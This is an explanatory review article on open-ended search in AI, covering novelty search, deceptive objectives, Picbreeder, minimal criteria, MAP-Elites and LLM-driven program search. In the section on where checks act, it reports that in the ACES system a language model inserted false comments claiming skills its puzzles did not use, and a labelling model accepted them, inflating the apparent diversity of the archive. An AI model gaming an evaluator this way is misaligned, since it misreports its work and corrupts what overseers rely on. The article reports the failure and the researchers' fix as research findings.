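# Open-ended search: can novelty and interestingness replace a fixed objective?

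## Search, objectives and evaluators

Open-ended search is a family of methods in artificial intelligence and artificial life that aim to keep producing new and worthwhile things without a final goal. These methods are modeled on biological evolution, which has produced new forms of life for billions of years without anyone directing it. Researchers in artificial life, a field that studies lifelike processes inside computers, first tried to copy this with digital worlds whose inhabitants had only to survive and reproduce. In one of them, Tierra, some self-copying programs evolved into parasites, and others then evolved immunity. But Lehman and Stanley (2011) observe in *Abandoning Objectives* that Tierra and similar worlds all struggled to keep producing anything new. Later methods reward novelty, variety or interestingness directly, and people now use them outside artificial life to train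 robots, find mathematical constructions and run whole research projects with language models.

Most machine learning is what *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) calls directed search. A designer writes a formula for the desired outcome, and a program adjusts its candidates until the formula gives a high value. The formula both guides the search and distinguishes success from failure. Open-ended search has no such formula, so it needs another way to tell whether a result is a success.

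### The loop, and how it goes wrong

Both kinds of search run the same loop: generate candidates, evaluate them, keep some, and generate new ones from those. For example, suppose a small neural network steers a robot through a simulated maze by turning its sensor readings into movements, and the goal is to find a network that gets the robot to the exit within a fixed time. The program starts with random networks. It runs each one, measures the robot's final distance from the exit, keeps the networks that got closest, and runs copies of them with small random changes.

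The *objective* here is closeness to the exit, a fixed measure of the desired end result that the search tries to increase. It is also a *checkable objective*, because the simulator can determine whether the robot got there without relying on anyone's impression. The *evaluator* is whatever decides which candidates the search keeps. In the maze, it is a line of code that computes a distance. Elsewhere it may be a person picking out pictures, or a language model instructed to judge whether an idea is interesting, and in those cases there may be no checkable objective.

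Suppose the exit is ten metres north of the start. One corridor runs straight towards it but ends at a wall a metre short, while the open route heads south and loops round. The program keeps a network that sends the robot up the dead end, because it finishes one metre from the exit, and discards one that has learned the first half of the real route but finishes fourteen metres away. Small changes to the dead-end network only move the robot within the corridor or leave it farther from the exit, so later generations keep ending at the same wall.

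This is *deception*, where improving the objective score step by step leads away from the solution. The discarded network was a *stepping stone*, an intermediate result that makes a later one reachable, whether or not the two are similar. Lehman and Stanley's example is the finger trap, a woven tube that grips the fingers harder as they pull, so escaping starts with pushing them further in. They attribute deception to the objective rather than the search algorithm. In their maze experiments, a search that ignored the exit reached it in fewer trials than one that aimed for it. Designers can sometimes provide the stepping stones themselves, as a series of increasingly difficult tasks, but only if they know in advance what the stepping stones are.

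Researchers disagree about how often deception matters. Lehman and Stanley cite critics who think its importance is exaggerated, and also an argument that only deceptive problems are hard. In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, they suspect that deception grows with ambition, so that the more ambitious the objective, the less its slope reveals about how to reach it. That is plausible for a maze with many turns, and more plausible for a goal like "invent a useful theory", where nobody can say what partial progress would look like.

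A search that relies on stepping stones stores them in an *archive*, a set of earlier finds that it branches from and uses to measure how new a find is. In novelty search, the method Lehman and Stanley propose, a network scores well if its robot stops where few earlier robots have stopped. The robot fourteen metres from the exit now survives because that spot is new.

Such a score is only indirectly related to what the designer wants. Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish the designer's ideal objective from the explicit incentives, which are what the algorithm actually rewards. In directed search, the incentive is nearly always derived directly from the ideal. In open-ended search, it is closer to a hypothesis about which pressures will produce good results. They give the example of evolution, which produced intelligence even though survival and reproduction encode nothing about it. That success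 makes the hypothesis plausible, but one case doesn't show that it is reliable. They also argue that this indirectness makes open-ended systems harder to keep safe.

### New, true, worth having

People want a discovery to be new, to be true (or, for a device or a program, to work), and to be worth having. An evaluator may measure one of these well and miss the others entirely.

In November 2023, Merchant and colleagues at Google reported 2.2 million new crystal structures and listed almost 400,000 of them as stable. Machine learning proposed the structures, and the evaluator was a quantum-mechanical calculation of whether each compound would lower its energy by splitting into others. In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) examined samples of the results as experimental chemists and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were at once novel,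 credible and useful.

On novelty, they drew ten entries at random and could match every one to a crystal structure already on record. Credibility suffers because the calculation describes matter at absolute zero and leaves out entropy, so it puts nearly identical metal atoms in separate, orderly positions, when in a real furnace they would almost certainly mix. Practical use is limited too, since more than 18,000 entries contain radioactive elements such as actinium, of which a ton of uranium yields less than a milligram. Ten entries is a small sample, but the false ordering shows up across the whole database because it lowers a crystal's symmetry. The four most common symmetry types among the predictions, which cover about a third of all entries, lack a centre of symmetry, while only one of the 24 most common types in the standard catalogue of known crystals does. The calculation tested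 stability, as it was built to do, but it didn't test novelty or use. In *Discovery of Crystalline Inorganic Solids in the Digital Age*, Antypov, Vasylenko and colleagues (2025) call a computed structure a candidate until somebody has made it, as many chemists would.

Mathematics has much better tests of truth, but they leave the same gaps, since a proof can be correct without being new. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) tallies a public register of AI work on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Around 60 entries record results with no significant human contribution and no comparable earlier literature. For about 25 more, comparable literature was found afterwards. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026), an account of an AI run on open questions in the theory of Banach spaces (a branch of analysis), lists about 125 full solutions, along with some 140 questions that the literature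 had already answered and about 115 whose answers it implied. The paper warns that even the "potentially new" solutions may already be in print under other terminology.

A result can meet a fixed objective without being of interest to anyone. *OEIS Open* (2026) has language models try to prove conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, and counts only proofs of a conjecture or its negation. The available data are not enough to reliably estimate how much interest mathematicians have taken in these conjectures, and for 47% of them the encyclopedia's entry lists no links or references. Some of the conjectures were also probably mistranslated into formal language, and a correct proof of a mistranslated conjecture proves a different statement from the original.

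Worth is the hardest of these qualities to build into an evaluator. Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, note that AI discovery has advanced fastest where checking is easy and automatic, as in code, mathematics and simulation. A drug candidate may need years of trials, but people know what would count as success, which may not be true of a new concept. Entropy proved its worth through theories and technologies that later depended on it, so no evaluator of the day could have scored it properly. Cao and Yang call this the verifier gap. It is a good reason to keep some finds that seem useless, but it offers no way to tell which of them will prove valuable.

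### Where a check can act

It also matters where in the search loop a check is applied. A check can be used to select the candidates the search builds on, to decide what enters the archive, or to assess the final output. Novelty search has a separate rule for each. It selects the parents of the next generation by their novelty score, and it adds a network to the permanent archive if that score passes a threshold. Lehman and Stanley state that the program must still test every network against the goal to know when to stop. Because the objective only determines when the search stops, it can't lead the search into a dead end, even if it is deceptive.

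A single check can also do all of these jobs at once. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an example, Google DeepMind's FunSearch, with the help of one of its makers. FunSearch looks for large cap sets, which are collections of points in a high-dimensional grid with no three on a line. A language model writes and rewrites short programs that rank the points. An automatic evaluator uses each ranking to build a set, verifies that the set is valid, and gives larger valid sets higher scores. The search then builds on the high-scoring programs. Because the check is exact, an invalid set cannot pass as a find. The search could still get stuck, because even an exact score can be deceptive, as the distance in the maze was.

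An error in admitting entries to the archive does more lasting damage, because the archive also supplies the starting points for further search. Dharna and colleagues describe such an error in ACES, a system that writes programming puzzles and tries to fill an archive with every combination of ten skills. One language model wrote a puzzle for a chosen combination, the system confirmed that the code ran correctly, and another model read the code and labelled the skills it needed, which determined the puzzle's place in the archive. In a test run that started from only three puzzles, the writing model began to add comments at the top of its code claiming skills such as tree traversal and string manipulation, which the code did not use. The labelling model copied these claims, so most of the archive filled up and the run looked very diverse. New puzzles can be built from mislabelled ones, and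 removing the bad puzzles at the end cannot supply the good ones that the search never reached. The researchers responded by showing the labelling model the code without its comments.

### Novel and learnable

For a long time the field had no agreed definition of open-ended search. The most widely used definition now comes from *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024). Under this definition, a system is open-ended from the perspective of an observer if and only if the sequence of artifacts it produces is both novel and learnable. An artifact may be a design, a proof, a game strategy or a scientific paper.

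The observer watches the artifacts arrive and tries to predict later ones. Write $\ell(t,T)$ for the observer's error in predicting artifact number $T$ after studying the first $t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over chance. The system is novel if

$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

In words: freeze the observer's knowledge at any moment, pick any later artifact, and a still less predictable one lies beyond it. The system is learnable if

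$$\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall t' \text{ with } t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)],$$

which means that studying more of the history always makes a given artifact easier to predict. One can picture a grid of errors, with a row for each amount of history studied and a column for each future artifact. Novelty requires that along every row, however far to the right one has gone, a larger number is still to come. Learnability requires that the numbers fall down every column.

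Each condition rules out cases that satisfy the other. A television showing pure static is learnable up to a point, but it fails the novelty condition because once an observer has learned the statistics of the static, later frames are no harder to predict. If someone keeps switching the television to unrelated random channels, the surprises continue, but the learnability condition fails because past channels do not help predict the next. Hughes and colleagues' example of meeting both conditions is a research laboratory whose papers are read by a student elsewhere. Later papers would astonish the student who knows only the early ones, and each paper the student reads makes the next easier to follow.

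Novelty, learnability and interestingness all depend on the observer. An oracle that already knew perfect play would find nothing novel in AlphaZero, the program that learned Go by playing against itself. An average club player would eventually find its moves too strange to learn from. An expert would fall between the two, finding the moves novel but still learning from them. The observer decides what is interesting by choosing an error measure, which determines the features worth predicting. The only restriction is that the observer must choose it without knowledge of the system. Hughes and colleagues treat human observers as the most important, and *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) uses their definition to discuss the risks of open-ended systems.

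Neither condition requires an artifact to be true, because the error $\ell$ compares the artifact with a prediction of it, not with the world. A laboratory that published an increasingly elaborate, internally consistent body of invented physics could satisfy both conditions for its reader. Hughes and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that a system able to create knowledge must check its work against a source of evidence, but their definition does not include this requirement. They also grant that an open-ended system may end up producing obscure theorems or useless proteins, so the definition does not guarantee worth either.

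Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, raise the related objection that an agent can go on producing novel and learnable behaviour without getting better at anything. In their example, an agent chooses among a fixed set of $N$ levers, each with an exact payoff. Learning one payoff to unlimited precision yields infinite information, but picking the best lever never requires more than $\log N$. They therefore count only the information an agent needs to reach a given level of reward, and call an environment open-ended if some agent can keep that quantity growing in proportion to time. This definition reintroduces a reward, and so something very like the objective that open-ended search was meant to do without.

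Researchers disagree about whether a search needs a fixed objective and how to judge what it finds. Lehman and Stanley argue that objectives obstruct ambitious search, which does better by rewarding novelty than by rewarding progress toward a goal. Work on quality-diversity, which keeps the best solution of each kind, and on POET, which evolves obstacle courses together with the agents that cross them, suggests that local tests are enough, without a measure of overall progress. Hughes and colleagues are among those who think that models trained on vast amounts of human writing have absorbed human notions of what is interesting and can judge the results. Dharna and colleagues come close to the strictest view, that a result counts as a discovery only after an outside check, such as a proof, an experiment or an independent replication, has confirmed it.

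## The case against objectives: novelty search

Lehman and Stanley argue that the stepping stones to an ambitious goal usually don't resemble it, so a search that keeps whatever scores closest to the goal discards them. In the maze with the dead end, the robot that stops a metre short of the exit is closer to it than the robot on the open route, so measuring distance more precisely would only make the search more certain to keep the wrong robot.

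In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), Stanley and Lehman extended the argument to science, education and art. One of their examples, which *[Book Review] Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* retells, is the computer. The first electronic computers depended on vacuum tubes, which engineers had developed for radio and telephony. Someone who set out a thousand years ago to build a computing machine would hardly have begun with vacuum tubes, and an evaluator that scored inventions by their likeness to a computer would have given them a zero.

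Hindsight makes such examples persuasive. But people have also announced goals in advance and reached them by working towards them, as with the Moon landing. Collecting cases on either side cannot settle how often the stepping stones are hidden. Experiments can do better, because a program can run the same search many times with and without the objective.

### How the algorithm works

To set up novelty search, a designer first chooses a *behaviour descriptor*, the few numbers by which the program compares what candidates do. In the maze it is the pair of coordinates where the robot stops. The program runs each network, records its descriptor $x$, and finds the $k$ nearest descriptors in the current population and the archive. The novelty score is the mean distance to them:

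$$\rho(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{dist}(x,\mu_i),$$

where $\mu_i$ is the $i$-th nearest neighbour. Lehman and Stanley set $k$ to 15. The highest scorers become parents, and any descriptor that scores above a threshold $\rho_{\min}$ enters the archive, so that a later robot earns little by returning to a place the search left many generations ago.

Take $k=3$ and four stored endpoints: (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (8,8). A robot that stops at (1,1) lies 1, 1 and 1.41 from its three nearest neighbours, so it scores about 1.14. A robot that stops at (6,7) lies 2.24 from (8,8), but 8.49 and 8.60 from the next two, and scores about 6.44. The program prefers the robot at (6,7), and it would do so even if the exit were right beside (1,1). With a threshold of 6, the point (6,7) also enters the archive. A later robot that stops next to it, at (6,6), then scores only 3.88. (In their mazes Lehman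 and Stanley squared the distances, which changes these scores but not their order.)

Lehman and Stanley raise the objection that novelty search might wander forever and do no better than trying everything, since novelty carries no information about where the exit is. They answer that there are far fewer behaviours than networks. Countless different networks drive the robot into the same corner, and all of them count as one behaviour. Walls and physics further limit what a robot can do. It also helps that simple behaviours come first. The underlying algorithm, NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), starts with very small networks and adds neurons and connections over the generations. A two-legged robot, for example, initially earns a high score for falling over in a new way. Once the search has used up the ways of falling, only a robot that stays upright for a while can do anything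 new.

Lehman and Stanley find support in a view from biology that they describe as growing but controversial. Stephen Jay Gould argued that life became more complex largely by drift. It began near the minimum complexity that a cell needs to reproduce, so it could drift only toward greater complexity. Other biologists add that strong selection can hold innovation back, because it removes every departure from what currently works best. Lehman and Stanley see novelty search as a faster version of something that evolution does passively, though they don't claim that evolution seeks novelty.

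### Mazes and a walking robot

Lehman and Stanley tested two searches in a medium maze and a hard one. One rewarded closeness to the exit and the other rewarded novelty. The simulated robot had six sensors that measured the distance to the walls and four that indicated the rough direction of the exit. Both searches used NEAT with identical settings and a population of 250, and each run could test up to 250,000 networks. As a control, a third search gave every network a random score. A run succeeded if some robot finished within five units of the exit.

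In the medium maze, both methods succeeded in all 40 runs, but novelty search needed 18,274 evaluations on average and objective-based search needed 56,334. Random scoring succeeded in 21 runs. In the hard maze, where the robot must first move well away from the exit, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs, objective-based search in three and random scoring in four. The objective's failure to beat random scoring there is clear evidence that it was deceptive, though the researchers had built the maze to be deceptive. Novelty search ignored the exit when scoring robots, but the networks could still sense the exit's direction, and the designers had chosen final position as the descriptor because the task was to reach a place.

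Lehman and Stanley tested how much performance depends on that descriptor. When they recorded the robot's position 200 times per trial, giving a descriptor of 400 numbers, performance hardly changed. They also divided the maze into squares and treated all robots that finished in the same square as identical. Even the worst version, a four-by-four grid, usually found the exit, though it took about three times as long as the original. But when they used closeness to the exit as the descriptor and rewarded new values of it, only 11 of 40 runs succeeded. That descriptor treats all points on a circle around the exit as the same behaviour, so a robot on the correct route may not count as new if another robot has already reached a dead end at the same distance from the exit. A very coarse descriptor can still work if it distinguishes behaviours that lead towards the exit from dead ends.

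Herel, Zogatova and colleagues (2022) independently found the same pattern with a smaller margin in *Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms*. They rebuilt the mazes with a simpler kind of network and without NEAT. In 50 runs on the hard maze, novelty search succeeded 23 times and objective-based search never did. The near-perfect success rate in the original experiment must therefore have depended partly on NEAT or other details of the set-up.

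Herel and colleagues also object that novelty search needs a supervisor to define how behaviours differ, whereas in nature the environment does this. Their alternative, Sugar Search, scatters rewards at random over the maze and gives each one only to the first robot that reaches it. It has no archive or distance formula, and it solved the hard maze in 35 of 50 runs. But their objection still partly applies to Sugar Search, because spreading rewards over the floor favours robots that reach new positions, which is also a choice about which differences count. In Atari games where the software did not provide the player's position, Herel and colleagues had to reward new screen images instead.

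An objective can work well in the hard maze once somebody has built the stepping stones into it. Woolley and Stanley (2013), in *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, re-ran the maze and included an objective that rewarded robots for passing waypoints along the true route. That objective needed 26,954 evaluations on average, compared with 33,320 for novelty search. An objective that rewarded only closeness to the exit succeeded in just four of 30 runs. These results fit Lehman and Stanley's argument, which concerns goals whose stepping stones nobody knows, but they also limit the argument to such goals.

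Their other experiment used a simulated two-legged robot, which had 15 seconds to walk as far as it could. It controlled six joint movements and had only two sensors, which registered whether each foot touched the ground. Lehman and Stanley left out the usual aids, such as forcing the gait to be symmetrical. The descriptor was the robot's position at every second. Over 50 runs, the best walkers from novelty search covered 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for those from objective-based search. The longest walks were 13.7 metres with novelty search and 6.8 metres with the objective. More than 40% of the objective-based runs settled on robots that took fewer than four steps. This is probably because lunging forward and falling scores well at first, while a promising but clumsy leg rhythm leads to an early fall and a low score.

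This result is harder to interpret than the maze result. The novelty score used a whole track of positions, while the objective used only the distance covered. Lehman and Stanley defend the difference, arguing that adding the track to the objective would have favoured a particular style of walking. But walking far is also one of the few ways to leave a track unlike all earlier ones, so rewarding novelty in this task partly rewards distance.

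They warn against concluding that novelty search is better than search with an objective. For example, novelty search does not reward refining a solution once it has been found, so they suggest using an objective-based search to tune its rough solutions. When another researcher, Jean-Baptiste Mouret, repeated the maze experiment with a different algorithm, novelty alone found solutions fastest, but novelty combined with the objective found more exact ones.

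### Picbreeder

Part of the inspiration for the case against objectives came from Picbreeder, a website for breeding pictures that Stanley and his students built in 2007. According to Lila Sciences' *What's a Science Startup Doing with an Open-Endedness Team?* (2026), Stanley once picked a picture on the site that looked like an alien face, and several generations later its descendant looked like a racing car.

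Each picture on the site comes from a small neural network that takes the coordinates of a point and returns its brightness or colour. The network combines simple functions, such as a bell curve, which makes a pattern symmetrical, and a sine wave, which makes it repeat. A visitor selects the pictures they like from a set of 15, and NEAT produces 15 variations of those. Visitors can publish a result for anyone else to continue from. Secretan, Beato and colleagues (2011), in *Picbreeder*, counted more than 7,000 published pictures from over 140,000 generations of breeding. The site's only overall goal is to accumulate pictures that at least one person finds interesting, with human taste as the evaluator and the published pictures as the archive.

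The best-known picture, a skull, took 74 generations to breed. Its ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and the people who selected those shapes liked them for their own sake. Stanley said in a University of Central Florida statement that the most impressive pictures were almost always ones their breeders had not been aiming for.

Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, then tried to recreate six Picbreeder images on purpose. They kept the same algorithm and the same kind of network, but a program replaced the human who selected pictures, scoring each one by its similarity to the target. Each target got 20 runs of up to 30,000 generations, with 150 pictures per generation instead of Picbreeder's 15.

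| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Runs that reached it (of 20) | Average generations in those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 | 3,774 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | – |

One failed attempt to evolve the skull went through 4.5 million pictures, whereas the breeders in the original line of descent saw about 1,100, at 15 a generation. The similarity score worked on an easier task. When Woolley and Stanley supplied the right network structure for the simple pattern and left only five connection strengths to find, 19 of 20 runs succeeded, which suggests that the score itself was not to blame for the failure. The early ancestors of the eye look nothing like an eye, and Woolley and Stanley argue that a score which captured likeness to the target even better would do more harm, because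 it would penalise early ancestors more heavily.

The choice of targets weakens the comparison, however. Woolley and Stanley picked the skull because somebody had already found it. Some of the thousands of published pictures were bound to be striking, and the figure of 74 generations counts only the lineage that led to the skull, leaving out those that produced little of interest. A Picbreeder user who wanted a skull would probably have failed too. Woolley and Stanley call re-evolving it from scratch virtually impossible even for a person, and they report that visitors who arrive with a target in mind often become frustrated. The experiment is good evidence that likeness to the skull is a poor guide to its ancestors, but not that following one's taste is a better way to obtain a skull.

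Woolley and Stanley respond that Picbreeder should be judged by whether it keeps producing interesting pictures, regardless of which ones. They argue that evolution likewise never produced the same organism twice. This standard is reasonable for pictures, but a steady supply of other interesting molecules is less useful to somebody who needs a treatment for a particular disease.

More recent work has overturned part of the 2011 finding. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune and colleagues, including Stanley and Lehman, trained a network to reproduce the skull picture using gradient descent. This standard way of training neural networks calculates how to change each connection to reduce the error. The network reproduced the picture precisely. The failed runs of 2011 are therefore evidence about pursuing a target by random mutation and selection, and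 do not show that a search with a target can't reach it.

The two networks that draw the skull are built differently inside. Each neuron's activity over the whole picture is itself a picture, so Kumar and colleagues could look at every step of the construction. The Picbreeder network builds the skull from separate, reusable features. In the trained network, pieces of the same feature are scattered and interfere with unrelated features. Changing a single connection varies meaningful features of the skull much more cleanly in the Picbreeder network than in the trained one. If this holds more widely, optimizing for an objective can reach the goal and still leave a poor stepping stone for further search.

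The cause remains uncertain, because the two networks came from different training methods as well as different goals. The 2011 runs help here because they used NEAT throughout. Even the successful runs produced bloated networks. The simple pattern took 23 connections on average, compared with five in the original. Woolley and Stanley think the objective encouraged patching, because it rewarded each small repair that increased the likeness, and these repairs added structure. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models are disordered in the same way, but their evidence comes from networks that each draw one picture, and they do not claim that Picbreeder's search method is better.

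### What a person adds

A distance formula scores all equally remote spots the same, whether or not they could lead to anything useful. In 2013, Woolley and Stanley tested what happens when a person chooses among the novel candidates. Users saw the paths of a dozen robots through the maze and marked the promising ones. They could then breed from these directly, run novelty search from them, or optimise them towards the exit. Six people who knew the field each produced five solutions per maze.

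In the hard maze, users needed 7,481 evaluations on average, less than a quarter of what novelty search needed alone. They made only about 32 choices per run, and 59% of these were requests for more novelty. The users could see the whole maze, but knowing the route doesn't seem to fully explain their result, because search using an objective with waypoints along the route still took more than three times as many evaluations.

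Woolley and Stanley think that people noticed things that are hard to put into a formula. People preferred robots that moved smoothly and avoided ones that made needless loops, even if these had got far along the right path. Woolley and Stanley suggest that a person watching a walking robot would see promise in a rhythmic swing of the legs even if the robot then fell over. On Picbreeder, people recognise symmetry and likenesses to real objects. People can also change their minds during a search and pursue something they did not know was possible when they began.

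However, the users in this experiment had a goal. The researchers had asked them for robots that reach the exit, and one of the buttons ran an ordinary search towards it. There was no formula for identifying the steps that led there, but the simulator could verify that a robot had reached it. The result therefore supports human judgement of stepping stones more than it supports searching without a goal. Picbreeder is a purer example of such a search, but nobody has a comparable measure of success for it.

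People are also slow and get tired. Secretan and colleagues cite an estimate that one person lasts 10 to 20 generations. Picbreeder lets others continue from where one person stops, but most of its nearly 90,000 visits came from people who showed little interest in breeding anything. Its creators also concede that the results are not as good as the work of expert artists.

### Too much room

Novelty search does badly when there are too many ways to be new. Lehman and Stanley showed this by removing two outer walls from the hard maze. A robot could then leave the maze and stop anywhere on the empty plain outside, and each new stopping place counted as novel even though reaching it took no skill at navigating a maze. Novelty search succeeded in five of 100 runs. Objective-based search did no better, with two successes.

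The original success thus depended on the walls, which limited the possible behaviours so tightly that a robot had to learn to navigate to reach anywhere new. Lehman and Stanley expect similar trouble in tasks such as classifying images, where nothing like walls or gravity restricts what a candidate can do. Shahrzad, Fink and Miikkulainen (2018) write in *Enhanced Optimization with Composite Objectives and Novelty Selection* that, more generally, a search through a large space of behaviours can spend most of its effort in regions that will never contain anything useful.

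Novelty search can keep producing trivial novelty endlessly, even in a closed maze. After finding the exit, it can go on producing robots that each stop in a very slightly different place from every earlier one. Lehman and Stanley acknowledge that a human observer would find this underwhelming. They leave the difference between complex behaviour and interesting complex behaviour to later research.

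Their remedy for large spaces is a *minimal criterion*, a pass-or-fail test that a candidate must meet to be kept, with no reward for exceeding it. They take the idea from evolution, where every organism has to reproduce to continue its line, but organisms live in vastly different ways. One can therefore see evolution as a search for many ways of doing the same thing. In minimal-criterion novelty search, which they began to study in 2010, the program first discards the candidates that fail the test and then rewards novelty among the rest. In the maze without outer walls, the test might require the robot to finish inside the original boundary. The program would then discard robots that finish on the plain outside, so robots would again have to find their way around the walls to reach anywhere new.

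Such a test is less likely to mislead the search than an objective, because it doesn't rank the candidates that pass. A robot that stops far from the exit survives as easily as one that stops nearby. But the test can still discard a stepping stone. A rule that robots must stay inside the boundary throughout would also exclude a successful route that went round the outside. If the test is so strict that no early network passes, the search has nothing to build on. The designer doesn't have to define progress, but still has to know the problem well enough to decide what isn't worth keeping, which is easier in a maze than in mathematics or medicine.

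Other researchers have restored the objective and used novelty to help reach it. Shahrzad and colleagues did this with sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that put any list of a given length in order, and tried to use as few comparisons as possible. A program can test correctness exactly, because a network that sorts every combination of zeros and ones will sort any list of the same length. The problem is still deceptive, since a smaller network may be reachable only through a larger one. Their method selected the best candidates by size and correctness, then favoured the ones among them that behaved most differently from one another. For most list lengths above 11, it found smaller networks than the same method without the novelty step. Quality-diversity methods such as MAP-Elites instead combine novelty with an objective by letting candidates compete only with others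 that behave similarly.

Stanley and Lehman now work with outside checks at Lila Sciences, a company that applies AI to research on materials, chemistry and medicine. Stanley leads a team of nine there on open-ended search. Automated laboratories test what the company's models propose, in projects that include new mRNA therapies and quantum dots, tiny crystals used in electronics. David D'Ambrosio, a team member and former student of Stanley's, says that "a grounded goal" helps to focus the research, and that real applications expose assumptions that seemed safe in toy problems.

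## The case for local tests: quality-diversity and POET

Novelty search ignores how well a candidate performs, so in a large space it can use all its compute on new things that nobody wants. Quality-diversity methods and POET restore a local test of quality. In quality-diversity, a candidate competes only with similar candidates. In POET, a new obstacle course only has to be neither too easy nor too hard for the current agents. Neither approach requires anyone to specify what the search should eventually produce. Competition in nature is similarly local, in that woodpeckers compete with other birds for the insects under bark but not with animals in unrelated niches.

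### One champion per cell

The best-known quality-diversity method is MAP-Elites, short for Multi-dimensional Archive of Phenotypic Elites. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, explain it with robot designs. The user chooses a performance measure, such as speed, and a few features in which the designs should differ, such as height and weight, which together form the behaviour descriptor. Dividing each feature into ranges produces a grid, called the archive. Each cell holds at most one design, the best found so far within that cell's ranges.

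The program fills some cells by generating random designs and measuring them. It then repeatedly picks an occupied cell at random, makes a slightly changed copy of the design there, and measures the copy's speed, height and weight. The height and weight determine which cell the copy belongs to. If that cell is empty, the program puts the copy there. Otherwise, it keeps only the faster of the two designs.

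Here is a small invented grid, with speeds in metres per second. The arrows mark what changes when the program tries three new designs.

| | Light | Medium weight | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tall | empty → 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Medium height | 1.4 | 1.1 → 1.2 | empty |
| Short | 0.8 | empty | 0.3 |

Suppose the program copies the fastest robot, whose speed is 1.4, and the random change lengthens its legs. The copy is tall and light, with a speed of only 0.2. It enters the grid despite being the slowest design there, because no other robot is tall and light. Next, the program copies the tall, heavy robot, and the copy comes out smaller and lighter. It belongs in the central cell, and its speed is 1.2, so it replaces the robot there, whose speed is 1.1. Finally, another copy of the fastest robot stays light and of medium height, and reaches 1.3. The program discards it because its parent occupies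 the same cell and is faster, even though the copy is faster than every other robot in the grid. A search for speed alone would have kept the robot at 1.3 and discarded the one at 0.2.

The slow robot might become the ancestor of a fast tall design or of something in a different cell. The new occupant of the central cell had a parent from another cell, a move researchers call goal switching. Mouret and Clune cite an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues in which MAP-Elites found better solutions for each cell than a separate search devoted to that cell. This is good evidence for keeping the weaker kinds. Mouret and Clune's own experiments were preliminary, and they planned to redo them all.

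MAP-Elites stops different kinds of solution from competing with each other, but it still needs a performance measure that applies in every cell. In the maze, for example, each cell could be a patch of floor and the measure could be how quickly a robot got there. Distance from the exit would play no part, so the dead end would no longer attract the search. But someone still has to choose to sort robots by position and judge them by speed.

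The choice of features also limits what the search can find. Ten ranges on two features make 100 cells, while ten ranges on six features make a million, so users have to be selective. An empty cell is hard to interpret, because the combination may be physically impossible or the program may have failed to find it. A full cell is only as trustworthy as the measurement that put a design there, as the mislabelled puzzles in ACES showed. The method also needs a great many evaluations, as Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) note in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*. The paper's remedy relies on strong similarities among the best solutions in different cells, which a program can use to generate new candidates.

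### A robot that loses a leg

Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, used such a grid to prepare a six-legged robot for unforeseen damage. The robot had 18 motors, and 36 numbers defined each gait. The behaviour descriptor was the share of time each leg spent on the ground, recorded as one of five values from 0 to 1, which gives $5^6 = 15{,}625$ cells. The performance measure was walking speed in a simulator. The program simulated millions of gaits and stored about 13,000.

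The researchers then damaged the real robot. The robot tried a gait that the map predicted would be fast, estimated the gait's speed with an onboard camera, and revised the predictions for that gait and similar ones. If a gait that relied on the broken leg failed, the program also lowered its predictions for other gaits that relied on that leg. The trials stopped when a gait reached more than 90% of the best speed still predicted for any gait in the map. The table compares the results with a standard hand-designed gait.

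| Damage | Standard gait (m/s) | Gait from the map, median (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |

The damaged robot typically needed about a minute and eight trials to find a new gait. When the researchers applied the same kind of trial-and-error learning directly to the 36 numbers, without the map, it found no working gait. They also built maps from six features picked at random out of 63, and the results were much the same, so in this task, at least, the method did not depend on a clever choice of features.

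A search for the single fastest gait would have stored only that gait, which could have become useless when the robot lost a leg. The map was valuable because it also contained thousands of gaits that were slower on the intact robot. However, the researchers knew they wanted speed and could measure it both in the simulator and on the physical robot. The experiment is strong evidence for storing variety when conditions may change, but much weaker evidence about searches where nobody can define good performance.

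### Quality-diversity in program search

Systems that use language models to write programs now often use quality-diversity in a supporting role. The best known is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. A person gives it instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, and language models repeatedly rewrite the code. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to software for computing on encrypted data, explains that only correct, highly ranked programs go back into AlphaEvolve's database. According to *ThetaEvolve* (2025), AlphaEvolve's makers say that MAP-Elites inspired the database but give no details. OpenEvolve, an open-source counterpart, sorts programs into cells by features such as complexity and keeps the highest-scoring program in each.

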